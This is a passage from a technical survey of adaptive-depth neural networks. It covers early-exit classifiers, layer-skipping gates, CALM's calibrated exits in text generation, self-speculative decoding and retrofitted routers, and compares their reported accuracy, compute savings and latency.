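An image stops at classifier k if its highest class probability exceeds a threshold θₖ. To choose the thresholds, Huang and colleagues assume that an image stops at any classifier it reaches with the same probability q. The share of images that stop at classifier k is then

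qₖ = z(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹q

where z makes the shares add up to one. Suppose three classifiers sit at 20%, 50% and 100% of the full cost. With q = 0.5, the shares are 57%, 29% and 14%, and the average cost is 40% of a full pass. The engineer picks the q that fits the budget, then sets each threshold so that the right share of held-out images stops there. The budget therefore fixes in advance how many images count as easy, and the confidence scores only determine which ones.

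On ImageNet (1,000 classes), the network reached about 75% accuracy with an average of 1.7 billion FLOPs per image, six percentage points more than a ResNet using the same computation. On CIFAR-100 (100 classes), it matched a 110-layer ResNet's accuracy using a tenth of the computation. Much of this gain seems to come from the architecture. Huang and colleagues also applied the stopping rule to a series of five ordinary ResNets, running only the smallest on easy images, but this did no better than single ResNets. The comparison puts early stopping at somewhat of a disadvantage, because each ResNet in the series starts again from the raw image.

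### Gates that skip blocks

An early exit always drops the last layers. *SkipNet* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) puts a yes-or-no gate before each residual block, so the network can skip one block for an image and still run the next. The best gate was a small recurrent network that carries a memory from block to block and uses 0.04% as much arithmetic as a block. Convolutional gates used 12.5% or 19% as much and worked less well.

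Training has two stages. The first uses straight-through estimation, and the second uses reinforcement learning to minimise

prediction loss − (α/N) × number of blocks skipped

where N is the number of gates and α sets the reward for skipping. Reinforcement learning alone gave about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is what guessing would give. Gates that stayed soft throughout training and became hard only at test time reached 66.7%, against 90.8% for gates that were hard from the start, at similar computation.

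With both stages, SkipNet stayed within half a point of the full network's accuracy. The table's last column shows a simpler alternative, an ordinary network with fewer layers.

| Task | Full network | Its accuracy | Computation SkipNet saved | Accuracy of a shallower network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 layers | 93.6% | 50% | 92.5% (38 layers) |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 layers | 71.2% | 37% | 68.5% (38 layers) |
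| House numbers (SVHN) | 152 layers | 98.1% | 86% | 97.9% (38 layers) |
| ImageNet | 101 layers | 77.4% | 30% | 76.2% (50 layers) |

The largest saving, 86% on images of house numbers, is the least impressive because most of it was available without gates. An ordinary network with a quarter of the layers does almost as well.

*BlockDrop* (Wu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2017) chooses all the blocks to run before the main network starts. A small second network takes the image and outputs a probability of keeping each block. Its reward is 1 − (share of blocks used)² for a correct answer and a fixed penalty for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning works here because the main network is already trained to classify images, and because the second network's training starts with decisions about only the last block, then adds earlier blocks one at a time. Both networks then train together.

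BlockDrop's comparisons separate the benefit of using fewer blocks from the benefit of choosing blocks for each image. All the reduced networks below were trained further to adapt to their missing blocks.

| Blocks that run | CIFAR-10, about 17 of 54 | CIFAR-100, about 31 of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| The first ones | 71.3% | 57.9% |
| Random ones | 90.1% | 68.4% |
| A fixed set, spread evenly | 92.7% | 69.9% |
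| BlockDrop's choice for each image | 93.6% | 73.7% |
| All 54 | 93.2% | 72.2% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing blocks for each image improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points over a fixed set of the same size. Most of the saving was possible because hardly any images needed all 54 blocks. On CIFAR-100, a harder task, the gain was 3.8 points.

Making all the skipping decisions at once also saved time. The full 110-layer network took 24.1 milliseconds per image, and BlockDrop took 10.9. A variant that decided block by block, with the same accuracy and number of blocks, took 29.1 milliseconds, longer than the full network. SkipNet also decides block by block, and its reported savings are in FLOPs. Its gates need very little arithmetic, but that does not guarantee that it saves time.

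Both systems seem to use more computation on difficult images. SkipNet skipped more blocks on bright, clear pictures than on dark, blurry ones. It also skipped more on trucks, which it classified accurately, than on dogs. BlockDrop used few blocks for single, centred objects and many for cluttered scenes. However, running more blocks on a dark picture does not show that the extra blocks help classify it.

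Learned gates may also assign the same amount of computation to every input. In *Adaptive Computation Modules*, Wójcik, Devoto and colleagues (2025) divided the layers of an image transformer into four parts and used a gate to set how many to run for each patch of the image. When the training loss controlled only the average amount of computation, the gates assigned the same number to every patch. They had to add two loss terms that reward uneven computation, so some of the variation came from the training objective. With these terms, their model was more accurate than an early-exit version of the same transformer over a wide range of compute budgets, and early exit was competitive only at high budgets.

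### Overthinking

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, measured how often a network's later layers are unnecessary or harmful. They froze a trained VGG-16 and attached six classifiers, at 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its total computation. The task was to classify images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They say that a network overthinks an image if any of the six classifiers labels it correctly, because the remaining layers are then unnecessary. They call the overthinking destructive if the network's final answer is wrong.

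The first classifier was right on 24% of the images. The next five were the first to be right on another 15%, 14%, 6%, 8% and 4%, respectively. Of the remaining 29%, some were classified correctly only by the full network, and the rest were misclassified even by it. If the right answers were known in advance, stopping at the first correct classifier would therefore use 57% of the full computation on average.

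VGG-16 was right on 59% of the images, but at least one of the seven classifiers was right on 75%. On the 16% that make up the difference, an earlier classifier was right and the final one was wrong. Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up misleading detail. In one example, the first classifier recognised a banana by its overall shape, but the final one predicted "ice cream" because of the exposed top. The 75% figure is generous, though, because a network that is uncertain between two classes will sometimes predict the right one at some depth and the wrong one at the end.

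Stopping when the network is confident, a practical rule, recovers little of this. With this rule, the frozen network kept its original accuracy while using about 75% of the full computation, and its best accuracy at any threshold was 60.4%, less than two points above the original. Images that the network classifies correctly early but then gets wrong are hard to catch because the correct early predictions on them have an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

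Training the whole network together with its early classifiers raised the best accuracy to 63.4%. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that an early classifier harms an ordinary network. The loss weights may explain the difference. Kaya and colleagues gave each early loss a weight of 0.01 at first and raised it gradually, to only 0.15 for the first classifier, whereas Huang and colleagues weighted the early and final losses equally.

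### When inputs remove the savings

The savings depend on the input images. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, showed that changes too small for a person to notice can keep an image from stopping at any early exit. They scored networks from 0, when no image exits early, to nearly 1, when almost all stop immediately. Altering CIFAR-10 images lowered the score of a VGG-16 with early exits from 0.77 to 0.01, and scores fell by 90% to 100% across the networks tested. These alterations relied on full knowledge of the network, and the effect was weaker with less knowledge. Images altered to slow down a different network also cut the savings of SkipNet, which skips layers, from about 50% to 32%.

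This can overload a service that plans its capacity around the average computation per image. Suppose the average image needs 40% of the computation of a full pass, as in the three-classifier example, and the operator buys enough hardware for 50%. If a sixth of the traffic switches to images that run at full depth, the average reaches 50% and no spare capacity is left. This could happen without an attacker, for instance if cameras send darker pictures at night. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, point out that the same increase in a model's computation can be harmless or catastrophic, depending on the system's spare capacity, time limits, queues and handling of late answers.

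Training on altered images helps only partly. Using standard methods, Hong and colleagues raised the score under attack from 0.01 to about 0.32, but the score on normal images fell from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, and accuracy fell from 89% to 72%. They suggest flagging users whose images continue past the early exits unusually often.

Gu and colleagues propose a work budget, which limits how much work may enter a computationally heavy stage. A network with exits could apply this by stopping at a fixed depth and returning its latest prediction, which helps it stay on schedule but loses some accuracy. Lowering the confidence threshold when the system falls behind is less dependable. *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (2026) notes that this may not keep the processing of new data within a strict time limit, and its method switches whole models on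 and off instead.

Variable running time can also leak information, because it reveals which exit an image took. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) tests two defences: making exits partly random and adding dummy computation. Both hide the exit better but reduce the time saved by exiting early.

### One image, one label

All these methods are easier to apply to image classification than to text generation, because the network classifies each image independently. When an image exits at the second classifier, the system can discard its features, since no later image needs the outputs of the layers it skipped. A wrong label also doesn't affect later predictions. In text generation, a token that exits early leaves missing entries in the KV cache for the layers it skipped, and a wrong word chosen at an early exit becomes part of the input for every later token.

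## CALM: stopping early on easy words in text generation

Stopping early is as simple in some language tasks as in image classification, because the network gives each text one label. BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, can classify a film review as positive or negative. In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) added a classifier after each of BERT's layers and stopped at the first one whose entropy fell below a threshold. They trained the full model first and froze it while training the early classifiers, so these could not make the final one less accurate. On film reviews, early exits cut running time by 40% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. DistilBERT, a permanently smaller version of BERT, cut running time by about as much but lost 1.4 points. On a harder test, judging whether one sentence follows from another, early exits cut running time by only 11%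 for a 0.6-point loss.

Errors from early exits do more harm in text generation because they compound over later tokens, as Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*.

### Exits for each word of a translation

In *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained translation models in which each token can exit at a different layer. Like the original transformer, the models have an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation, attending to the encoder's output and to the words written so far. The encoder always runs in full. Each of the decoder's six layers can produce a prediction, and a small halting unit after each layer determines whether the token stops there.

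For German–English translation, the best halting unit was trained to stop at the lowest layer whose top choice is the correct word. If no layer gets the word right, a small penalty for depth makes layer 1 the target. Unlike a confidence threshold, this target discourages the network from using extra computation on words it would get wrong anyway.

This model used an average of 1.42 decoder layers per token and translated about as well as a standard six-layer model. But the same network matched the standard model when every token stopped at layer 3, so much of the saving did not depend on choosing a depth for each token. At an average of about two layers, the adaptive model scored 35.0 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 34.35 when every token stopped at layer 2. On a much larger English–French dataset, the adaptive model needed 2.4 layers on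 average to match the standard model.

Tokens at the start of a sentence tended to exit late, while those near the end tended to exit early, especially the full stop and the end-of-text marker.

### How CALM measures confidence

The translation models had no rule linking a token's exit to the quality of the finished text. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) supplied one in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM). Their main model was a small version of T5, with eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. After each decoder layer, CALM calculates a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the token exits if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers compared three ways of calculating this score.

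One confidence score is the gap between the probabilities of a layer's top two predictions. If the layer gives the most likely token a probability of 0.70 and the runner-up 0.10, the score is 0.60. Calculating it requires scoring all 32,128 tokens in the vocabulary, which takes about 33 million operations at this model's dimensions, compared with five or six million for running a decoder layer. The next layer can start during this calculation, so the check need not add to the running time.

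One score measures the **change in the hidden state** as the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the previous layer's. A value near 1 means the layer barely changed the vector's direction. The score takes almost no computation, but a token using it cannot normally exit before layer 2.

The **trained exit classifier** uses a single set of 513 weights, shared by all layers, to turn the hidden state into a score. Schuster and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained these weights to predict whether a layer's top choice matches the final layer's.

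The scores treat uncertainty differently. In the coin example, the gap stays small, so the token runs through all eight layers. The classifier is instead trained to predict whether more layers would change the chosen word, which is closer to measuring the benefit of more computation.

### A threshold that loosens along the text

An early mistake leaves more text to go wrong after it. Schuster and colleagues tested this by replacing one word of a summary with the model's tenth choice, and the damage was greater the earlier the replacement came. Replacing a word with the first layer's prediction did much less harm, because that prediction was usually right. They therefore let the threshold fall with position t:

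threshold = 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−τt/N)

Here N is the maximum output length, λ is the base threshold and τ controls how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold starts at 0.82, reaches 0.73 halfway through and ends at 0.72. With a constant threshold, a single step of 0.01 could cut the similarity to the full model's text by more than ten points. The falling threshold gave finer control by offering settings in between.

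### From a tolerated loss to a threshold

CALM's calibration chooses λ. The user picks a measure of the distance between two texts, scaled from 0 to 1, and a tolerance δ. For summaries, the distance is 1 minus ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. CALM can measure the distance between the early-exit text and the full model's text, using only sample prompts. It can also measure how much worse the early-exit text scores than the full model's text against human-written references, which allows the two texts to differ in wording if they are equally good.

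CALM then tests thresholds from strict to lenient. At each one it generates texts for n calibration prompts, calculates their mean distance Ê, and computes

p = exp(−2n(δ − Ê)²)

with p = 1 if Ê is above δ. If the true mean distance exceeded the tolerance, a sample mean this low would occur with probability at most p. The search stops at the first threshold where p is above 0.05 and keeps the one before it. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1:

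| Threshold | Mean distance | p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.000003 | Accept |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.007 | Accept |
| 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.17 | Stop |

CALM would use 0.90. The mean distance at 0.85 is also within the tolerance, but 1,000 prompts are too few to rule out luck; with 10,000, the same mean would pass. The fixed order matters because picking the fastest of many thresholds that seemed to pass would favour one that passed by chance. If even the strictest threshold fails, CALM runs the full model. (Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter formula in practice.)

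This guarantees that, for at least 95% of the calibration sets one could draw, the mean distance on new prompts is at most δ. *Fast yet Safe* (2024) contrasts this kind of guarantee with a weaker one that holds only on average over calibration sets.

CALM's guarantee limits the average difference from the full model's outputs, not the difference for each text. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore permits nine outputs identical to the full model's and one with no words in common. The guarantee also does not cover errors that the distance measure misses. For example, changing "not guilty" to "guilty" hardly affects the ROUGE-L score of a long summary.

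The guarantee is "distribution-free", which *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) explains as requiring no assumptions about how the data are distributed. But new prompts must come from the same source as the calibration prompts. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) formally requires them to be independent and identically distributed. If an operator calibrates on news articles and users then send contracts, the guarantee no longer holds, and CALM has no step to detect the change.

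Thresholds vary a good deal between tasks. In *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models*, Bae, Ko and colleagues (2023) found that a threshold of 0.5 lowered the ROUGE-L score by about 5% on news summaries but 8% on summaries of chat conversations. For a set of translated talks, even when they allowed a 10% loss, the best threshold was 1.0, which rules out early exits. These results suggest that the loss could be large when one system's data drift, although they compare tasks and don't test drift directly.

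### The missing cache entries

Suppose token A stops after layer 4 of the eight-layer decoder, and the next token, B, continues to layer 8. At layer 5, B needs A's key and value, which aren't in the cache. The system can still calculate them exactly, because layer 5 computes keys and values from the output of layer 4, which A has. But layer 6 computes them from the output of layer 5, and A never went through layer 5.

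CALM follows Elbayad and colleagues in copying A's layer-4 state upward. Each skipped layer treats the copy as its input and applies its own key and value matrices to it. Writing W₆ for layer 6's key matrix and F₅ for the correction that layer 5 would have added, and leaving out normalisation:

- the key that B uses is W₆h₄
- the key that A would have had is W₆(h₄ + F₅(h₄))

The error is W₆F₅(h₄). By layer 8, it includes the missing corrections from layers 5, 6 and 7. Copying therefore works well if the skipped layers would have changed the hidden state only slightly.

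Filling in a skipped layer's key and value also takes about a fifth of the arithmetic of running the layer, by Elbayad and colleagues' count of operations at CALM's dimensions. The chip must also load the matrices that compute them. *FlexEE* (2026) aims to avoid this loading by leaving the upper layers' caches unchanged after an exit.

Schuster and colleagues measured the error from copying states with an oracle test, in which the stopping rule uses information that a real system would lack. Each token exited at the first layer whose top choice matched the final layer's, so only the copied states could change the text. The summaries used an average of 1.53 layers per token and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Copying the exit layer's keys and values instead of its state avoids computing them at each skipped layer, but this reduced the score to 23.02 because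 each layer's queries work with that layer's own keys.

Elbayad and colleagues found that a model didn't need to train with copied states to handle them. They trained one version with random exits and copied states, and another as if every token had run every layer. When tokens then exited at random in both, the second version did slightly better (35.5 BLEU against 35.3). They suspect that copying is harmless because residual connections already carry features upward unchanged.

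That was less true of larger models and longer texts. Bae and colleagues repeated the oracle test and found that copying lowered ROUGE-L on news summaries by 0.2 points for T5-small and 1.0 for T5-large. With LongT5, a version of T5 for long inputs, it lowered the score by 4.7 points on patent summaries and 8.0 on summaries that combine several news articles. The exit layer and the final layer always predicted the same word, but their hidden states were less alike in these cases, so the skipped corrections affected later tokens more. But LongT5 is a different model, so text length may not explain the whole increase.

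Their alternative avoids copying. The model has only two exits, one after the first few layers and one at the end. Tokens that exit early accumulate until some token needs the deep layers, which then process all of them together. This pass computes the missing keys and values, and it takes little longer than a pass for one token because most of the time goes to reading the weights. With the same model and a threshold of 0.5, the summaries of several articles scored 38.8 this way and 36.6 with copying. Most early-exiting tokens still end up going through every layer, so the method saves time but little arithmetic. It also shows how often the early and final predictions agree, which Bae and colleagues use to adjust the threshold while the system runs, though without CALM's guarantee.

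### What CALM saved

The table gives the average number of decoder layers per token and the speedup of the whole model. The tolerance allowed the quality score to fall by an average of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Exit signal | News summaries | English–French translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between top two | 3.75 layers, 1.96× | 3.19 layers, 2.10× | 1.65 layers, 1.63× |
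| Change in hidden state | 7.97 layers, 1.01× | 7.68 layers, 1.00× | 3.13 layers, 1.68× |
| Trained classifier | 6.49 layers, 1.71× | 5.05 layers, 1.97× | 3.36 layers, 1.11× |

At a tolerance of 0.05, summaries used 1.73 layers with the gap signal, and the speedup rose to 3.53×. Question answering sped up less, even though it used the fewest layers, because the answers averaged five tokens and the encoder, which never exits early, took up much of the running time. The hidden-state signal often did worse than giving every token the same number of layers.

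On summaries, the gap signal made the model almost twice as fast, even though the vocabulary check after every layer more than doubled the decoder's operations per token. Schuster and colleagues timed one request at a time on a TPU, Google's AI chip. Their baseline was the same program with the threshold set to its maximum, so it still had branches between layers that an ordinary model would not need.

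Bae and colleagues got much worse results, using LongT5 for the patent and multi-article summaries and T5-large for the other tasks. At thresholds that kept 99% of the full model's quality, CALM was slower than the full model on all four summarisation datasets, running at 0.65 to 0.86 times its speed. It gave no speedup on translation and was twice as fast on question answering. They attribute the poor results to the vocabulary checks and to filling the cache. They also found that very early exits could produce abnormally long texts, which take longer to generate even if each token needs little compute. Their own two-exit method was 1.07 to 2.76 times as fast as its full model. The two sets of CALM results may differ partly because of hardware and software, since the time a check adds depends on whether it overlaps with the next layer.

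CALM's speedups therefore apply to small encoder-decoder models serving one request at a time. Most current language models have only a decoder, which processes both the prompt and the reply. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* that newer language models offer less room for early exits.

### SkipDecode: one depth for each position

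*SkipDecode* is for decoder-only models and uses the same number of layers for every sequence in a batch at a given position. The prompt runs through every layer. The number of layers then falls linearly from a maximum at the first generated token to a minimum at the longest permitted length. For a 32-layer model with a target speedup of two, Del Corro and colleagues set these limits at 22 and 11 layers.

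The falling schedule also solves the cache problem. Each token runs the bottom layer and then skips to the top part of the stack. If one token uses layer 1 and layers 12 to 32, a later one might use layer 1 and layers 20 to 32. Every layer the later token uses has already processed all earlier tokens, so no cache entries are missing.

The table shows ROUGE-L scores for the 32-layer model, OPT-6.7B, on turning restaurant facts into a sentence, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news.

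| Target speedup | Layers actually used | Restaurants | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | All | 66.6 | 28.3 | 30.2 |
| 2× | 20–21 | 68.2 | 27.7 | 29.6 |
| 3× | 12–14 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 21.8 |
| 4× | 9 | 67.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| 5× | 7–8 | 65.7 | 19.3 | 18.5 |

Only the restaurant task supports the claim of a fivefold speedup with little loss. The speedups are also targets based on layer counts. At the 2× setting, the model used 20 or 21 layers on average instead of the target of 16, so the actual reduction was about 1.5 to 1.6 times. This is presumably because most texts ended before reaching the shallow part of the schedule.

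Del Corro and colleagues also adapted CALM's hidden-state signal to the smaller OPT-1.3B. At a twofold speedup on the restaurant task, CALM scored 35.8, compared with 65.7 for stopping every token at one fixed layer and 67.9 for SkipDecode. They attribute CALM's low score to copied states degrading the model's representation of the prompt, which the separate encoder in the original CALM had protected. The comparison therefore puts CALM at a disadvantage, since a decoder-only model can also run its prompt at full depth, as SkipDecode does.

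Elbayad and colleagues saw late exits at the start of sentences, which suggests that SkipDecode's falling schedule is reasonable on average, even though it sets depth by position and not difficulty. A benefit of the fixed schedule is that no input, however difficult or adversarial, can make a token use more computation than scheduled. However, the schedule makes serving less flexible, because a new request can join a running batch only if its position matches that of the others.

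*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) compared these remedies on Llama 3.2 1B with grade-school maths problems. At similar accuracy, a falling schedule generated tokens faster than copying states did. The paper's own method sends an exiting token through copies of the remaining layers with weights compressed to 4 bits, so the token still passes through the full number of layers. The copies fill the cache with keys and values close to the originals (an average cosine similarity above 0.97), and the model ran 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast as normal. But the whole batch switches to the compressed layers only when every sequence in it passes the exit test, so one difficult token can again delay the others.

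## Skipping layers in language models that are already trained

Most language models are trained with all their layers in use, and few organisations would train a large one from scratch just to be able to skip layers later. Retrofitting adds layer skipping to a model that is already trained, which makes sense only if the model still works well when some of its layers are skipped.

### How much of its depth a model needs

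*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scored each layer by how much it changes the vector passing through it, a measure called Block Influence, and deleted the lowest-scoring layers. Removing about a quarter of a model's parameters and computation preserved up to 90% of its performance. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) also found redundant layers.

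A figure of 90% can include large losses on some tasks. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) used the ShortGPT method to cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 32 layers to 24.

| Test | All 32 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics, two choices) | 78.4% | 64.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions, four choices) | 67.0% | 30.3% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 70.4% | 2.1% |
| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 31.1% | 0% |

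Random guessing would score 50% on PIQA and 25% on MMLU. On GSM8K, the shortened model got stuck repeating itself in 97% of its answers. However, deleting a layer removes it for every token, while a router can keep it for the tokens that need it.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured how this changed what all later layers computed. Nearly every layer seemed to matter for the token being predicted, but the layers in the second half depended very little on one another. Skipping a late layer therefore removes that layer's correction but has little effect on the layers after it, as Veit and colleagues found in image networks. Csordás, Manning and Potts also trained linear maps from the layers of a shallower model to those of a deeper one. The layers matched in order along the whole depth, which suggests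 that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse of depth across model sizes, training methods and task demands, though its measures were somewhat unstable. If a model uses its depth in much the same way on easy and hard tasks, a router has little existing variation to exploit, so the retrofit has to create it through training.

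### LayerSkip: training a model to predict earlier

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) first measured how many layers Llama1-7B needs to reach its final prediction for each token of a short program. The average was 23.45 of 32 layers, so even a perfect exit rule with no overhead could save only about 26% of the computation. Some seemingly easy tokens needed every layer, including the "for" that opens a loop. For another token, the model predicted "range" at layer 7, switched to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then switched back.

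LayerSkip continues training the model with two changes. One is layer dropout, which randomly skips layers during training so that the model relies less on the later ones. The chance of skipping layer l, counting from 0 in a model with L layers, is

p(l) = p_max × (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

When p_max is 10%, training never drops the first layer, but it drops a middle layer about 4% of the time and the last layer 10% of the time.

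The other change is a loss on predictions from intermediate layers. All exits share the model's existing output matrix, so the retrofit adds no new parts. Later exits get more weight in the loss, and each training step includes only some exits, because including them all at once slowed training and made the final layer less accurate.

| | Llama2-7B | After LayerSkip | Llama3-8B | After LayerSkip |
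|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia, layer 16 | 1,900 | 8.1 | 110,000 | 12.2 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia, layer 32 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 5.63 | 5.38 |
| Factual questions, layer 16 | 0.06% | 4.1% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Factual questions, layer 32 | 25.1% | 23.2% | 30.3% | 27.5% |
| MMLU, layer 32 | 46.0% | 43.1% | 66.5% | 60.5% |

The middle layer improved greatly but still answered few factual questions correctly. The full model also lost accuracy. Llama3-8B fell six points on MMLU, even though it received eight times as much additional training as Llama2-7B. Stopping halfway would therefore be a poor way to use these models.

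### Drafting with the early layers and checking with the rest

LayerSkip uses a model's early layers to draft several tokens one after another, then uses the remaining layers to check all the drafts in a single pass. It keeps the tokens before the first one that differs from the full model's choice, replaces that token with the full model's choice, and discards the rest. This is called self-speculative decoding. Ordinary speculative decoding works the same way but uses a separate, smaller model for the drafts.

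With greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable token, the output is the same as the full model would have produced alone. The first drafted token is kept only if it matches the full model's choice, and otherwise that choice replaces it. The next position therefore follows the same text that the full model would have written, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. This method also avoids CALM's problem of missing cache entries, because the checking pass runs the upper layers on the drafted tokens and stores their keys and values.

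Suppose a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first eight layers. The chip reads the weights of 4 × 8 = 32 layers to draft the tokens and 24 more to check them, for a total of 56. If the first three drafts are right and the check corrects the fourth, the system produces four tokens. Ordinary decoding would read 4 × 32 = 128 layers to produce the same four. If reading weights limits the speed, drafting is 2.3 times as fast, but it saves no arithmetic because all four positions still go through all 32 layers. If only the first draft is right, the system produces two tokens with 56 layer reads instead of the usual 64, and does twice as much arithmetic as ordinary decoding.

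In Elhoushi and colleagues' tests, checked drafting made Llama2-7B 1.54 to 1.86 times as fast and Llama2-13B 1.34 to 1.81 times as fast. On news summaries, the 7B model scored 0.078 on ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs, compared with 0.079 for the original model. When it stopped at layer 8 without a check, it scored 0.012. A 7B model trained from scratch on only 26 billion tokens had the largest speedup, 2.16 times.

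LayerSkip exactly reproduces the output of the retrained model, but not that of the original model. When turning requests into structured commands, an ordinary 24-layer model was right 85.9% of the time and the LayerSkip version 82.9%, whichever layer produced the drafts. Drafts from layer 18 were accepted 98.9% of the time but raised the speed to only 1.24 times normal. Drafts from layer 6 were accepted 76% of the time and doubled the speed, because each draft took so little time to produce. An earlier method, Draft & Verify, drafts by skipping middle layers and needs no retraining. With Llama2-13B, it was slower than LayerSkip on one summarisation task (1.56 times normal speed against 1.81) and faster on another (1.48 against 1.34).

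CALM needs an exit rule that identifies reliable predictions, because its mistakes stay in the text. LayerSkip checks its drafts, so a bad guess wastes time but does not affect the text. Every draft uses the same number of layers, and difficulty affects only how many drafts pass the check. More pass in predictable passages, so the upper layers run less often per token there. LayerSkip speeds up decoding rather than reducing computation, so the benefit should shrink when a chip is already busy with a large batch.

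### FlexiDepth: a router and an adapter for each layer

*Adaptive Layer-Skipping in Pre-trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) introduces FlexiDepth, which adds a router and an adapter to each of the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and leaves the original weights unchanged. When the router skips a layer, the token passes through the adapter, a small network that approximates the correction the layer would have made. The skipped layer still computes the token's key and value, so later tokens can attend to that token.

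This bypass seems to need both the adapters and the keys and values of skipped tokens. Li and Harris built a similar system that scored 66.6% on GSM8K with both, 4.0% without the adapters, and 0.8% without the keys and values.

Luo, Wang and Yan reported that FlexiDepth skipped 8 of 32 layers without losing benchmark performance. It used fewer layers for repeated text and fixed phrases than for arithmetic, as expected if depth followed difficulty. In later tests, however, *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) found that FlexiDepth ran 89% of the layers, or about 28.5 of 32, on 1,000 general instructions. Each token took 4.42 milliseconds, compared with 4.34 when the same model ran every layer without routing, so routing added more time than the skipped layers saved.

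Li and Harris found that FlexiDepth stayed close to the full model on MMLU (65.5% against 67.0%) but did worse on GSM8K (65.7% against 70.4%) and on a set of short programming problems (44.7% against 55.3%). Its GSM8K answers were also 13% longer, which reduced the saving, though total arithmetic still fell by 14%. *Dr.LLM* (2025) notes that training such retrofits takes hundreds of thousands of examples. It trains its own routers on 4,000 examples for which a search has already found good routes.

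### Residual gates

Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, used soft weighting to train their gates. Their method, GateSkip, computes

h_next = h + g(h) ⊙ F(h), with g(h) = σ(W·h + b)

where F is an attention or feed-forward step and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The bias b starts at 5, which makes every gate about 0.99, so the model starts out almost unchanged. A penalty then pushes the gates down while all the model's weights continue to train.

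During inference, GateSkip averages each token's gate values at a layer, ranks the tokens in the batch by this average, and skips the layer for a fixed share of them, those with the lowest averages. The total amount of computation is therefore set in advance, as in Mixture-of-Depths, and only how it is divided among tokens varies. Whether a token skips a layer also depends on the other tokens in the batch.

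A layer can still have something to add to a low-ranked token. In one attention layer, the average gate value was about 0.69 for skipped tokens and 0.70 for kept tokens, so a skipped token lost a correction that the gate would have passed on at about 69% of its strength on average.

GateSkip reportedly saves up to 15% of computation on long reasoning tasks while keeping over 90% of baseline accuracy. For the 1-billion-parameter model, that baseline is GateSkip with no layers skipped, and skipping lowered accuracy from 23.5% to 22.1%. The model without gates scored 31.0%, so adding the gates lowered accuracy more than skipping did. Larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy from skipping. An 8-billion-parameter model fell from 57.3% to 55.0% at the same saving.

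The claim that a model can keep its baseline quality with nearly 50% less computation comes from a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. It scored 36.5% before the retrofit, 49.0% with gates and no skipping, and 35.0% with 45% of the computation removed. Skipping lowered the score by 14 points, roughly cancelling the gain from the retrofit. Some of that gain may come from fine-tuning, which used training questions from the two benchmarks in the test. On multiple-choice tests, the same retrofit lowered the score from 46.3% to 36.7% before any skipping.

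Skipping reduced the arithmetic but saved little time. The 1-billion-parameter model generated 2,698 tokens per second with 5% of tokens skipped at each layer, 2,704 with 15% and 3,141 with 50%.

GateSkip gave its highest gate values to the marker that opens a text, high values to punctuation and content words, and low values to prepositions and articles. The opening marker is the same in every text, so difficulty cannot explain its high value. Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that later tokens use it as a reference point for attention. A token may therefore need computation because other tokens use it, even if what follows it is easy to predict.

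GateSkip works better when the whole model is trained. At 15% savings, accuracy was 12.7% with the original weights frozen, compared with 23.2% in a matching run that trained everything. But changing the weights can also disrupt a router that is already trained. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* reports that in a test of SkipGPT, another retrofit, the trained router ran 81% of the model's parts. After the model was fine-tuned further with the router held fixed, the router ran 97%, because it was receiving vectors unlike those it had been trained on.

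### One route for the whole input

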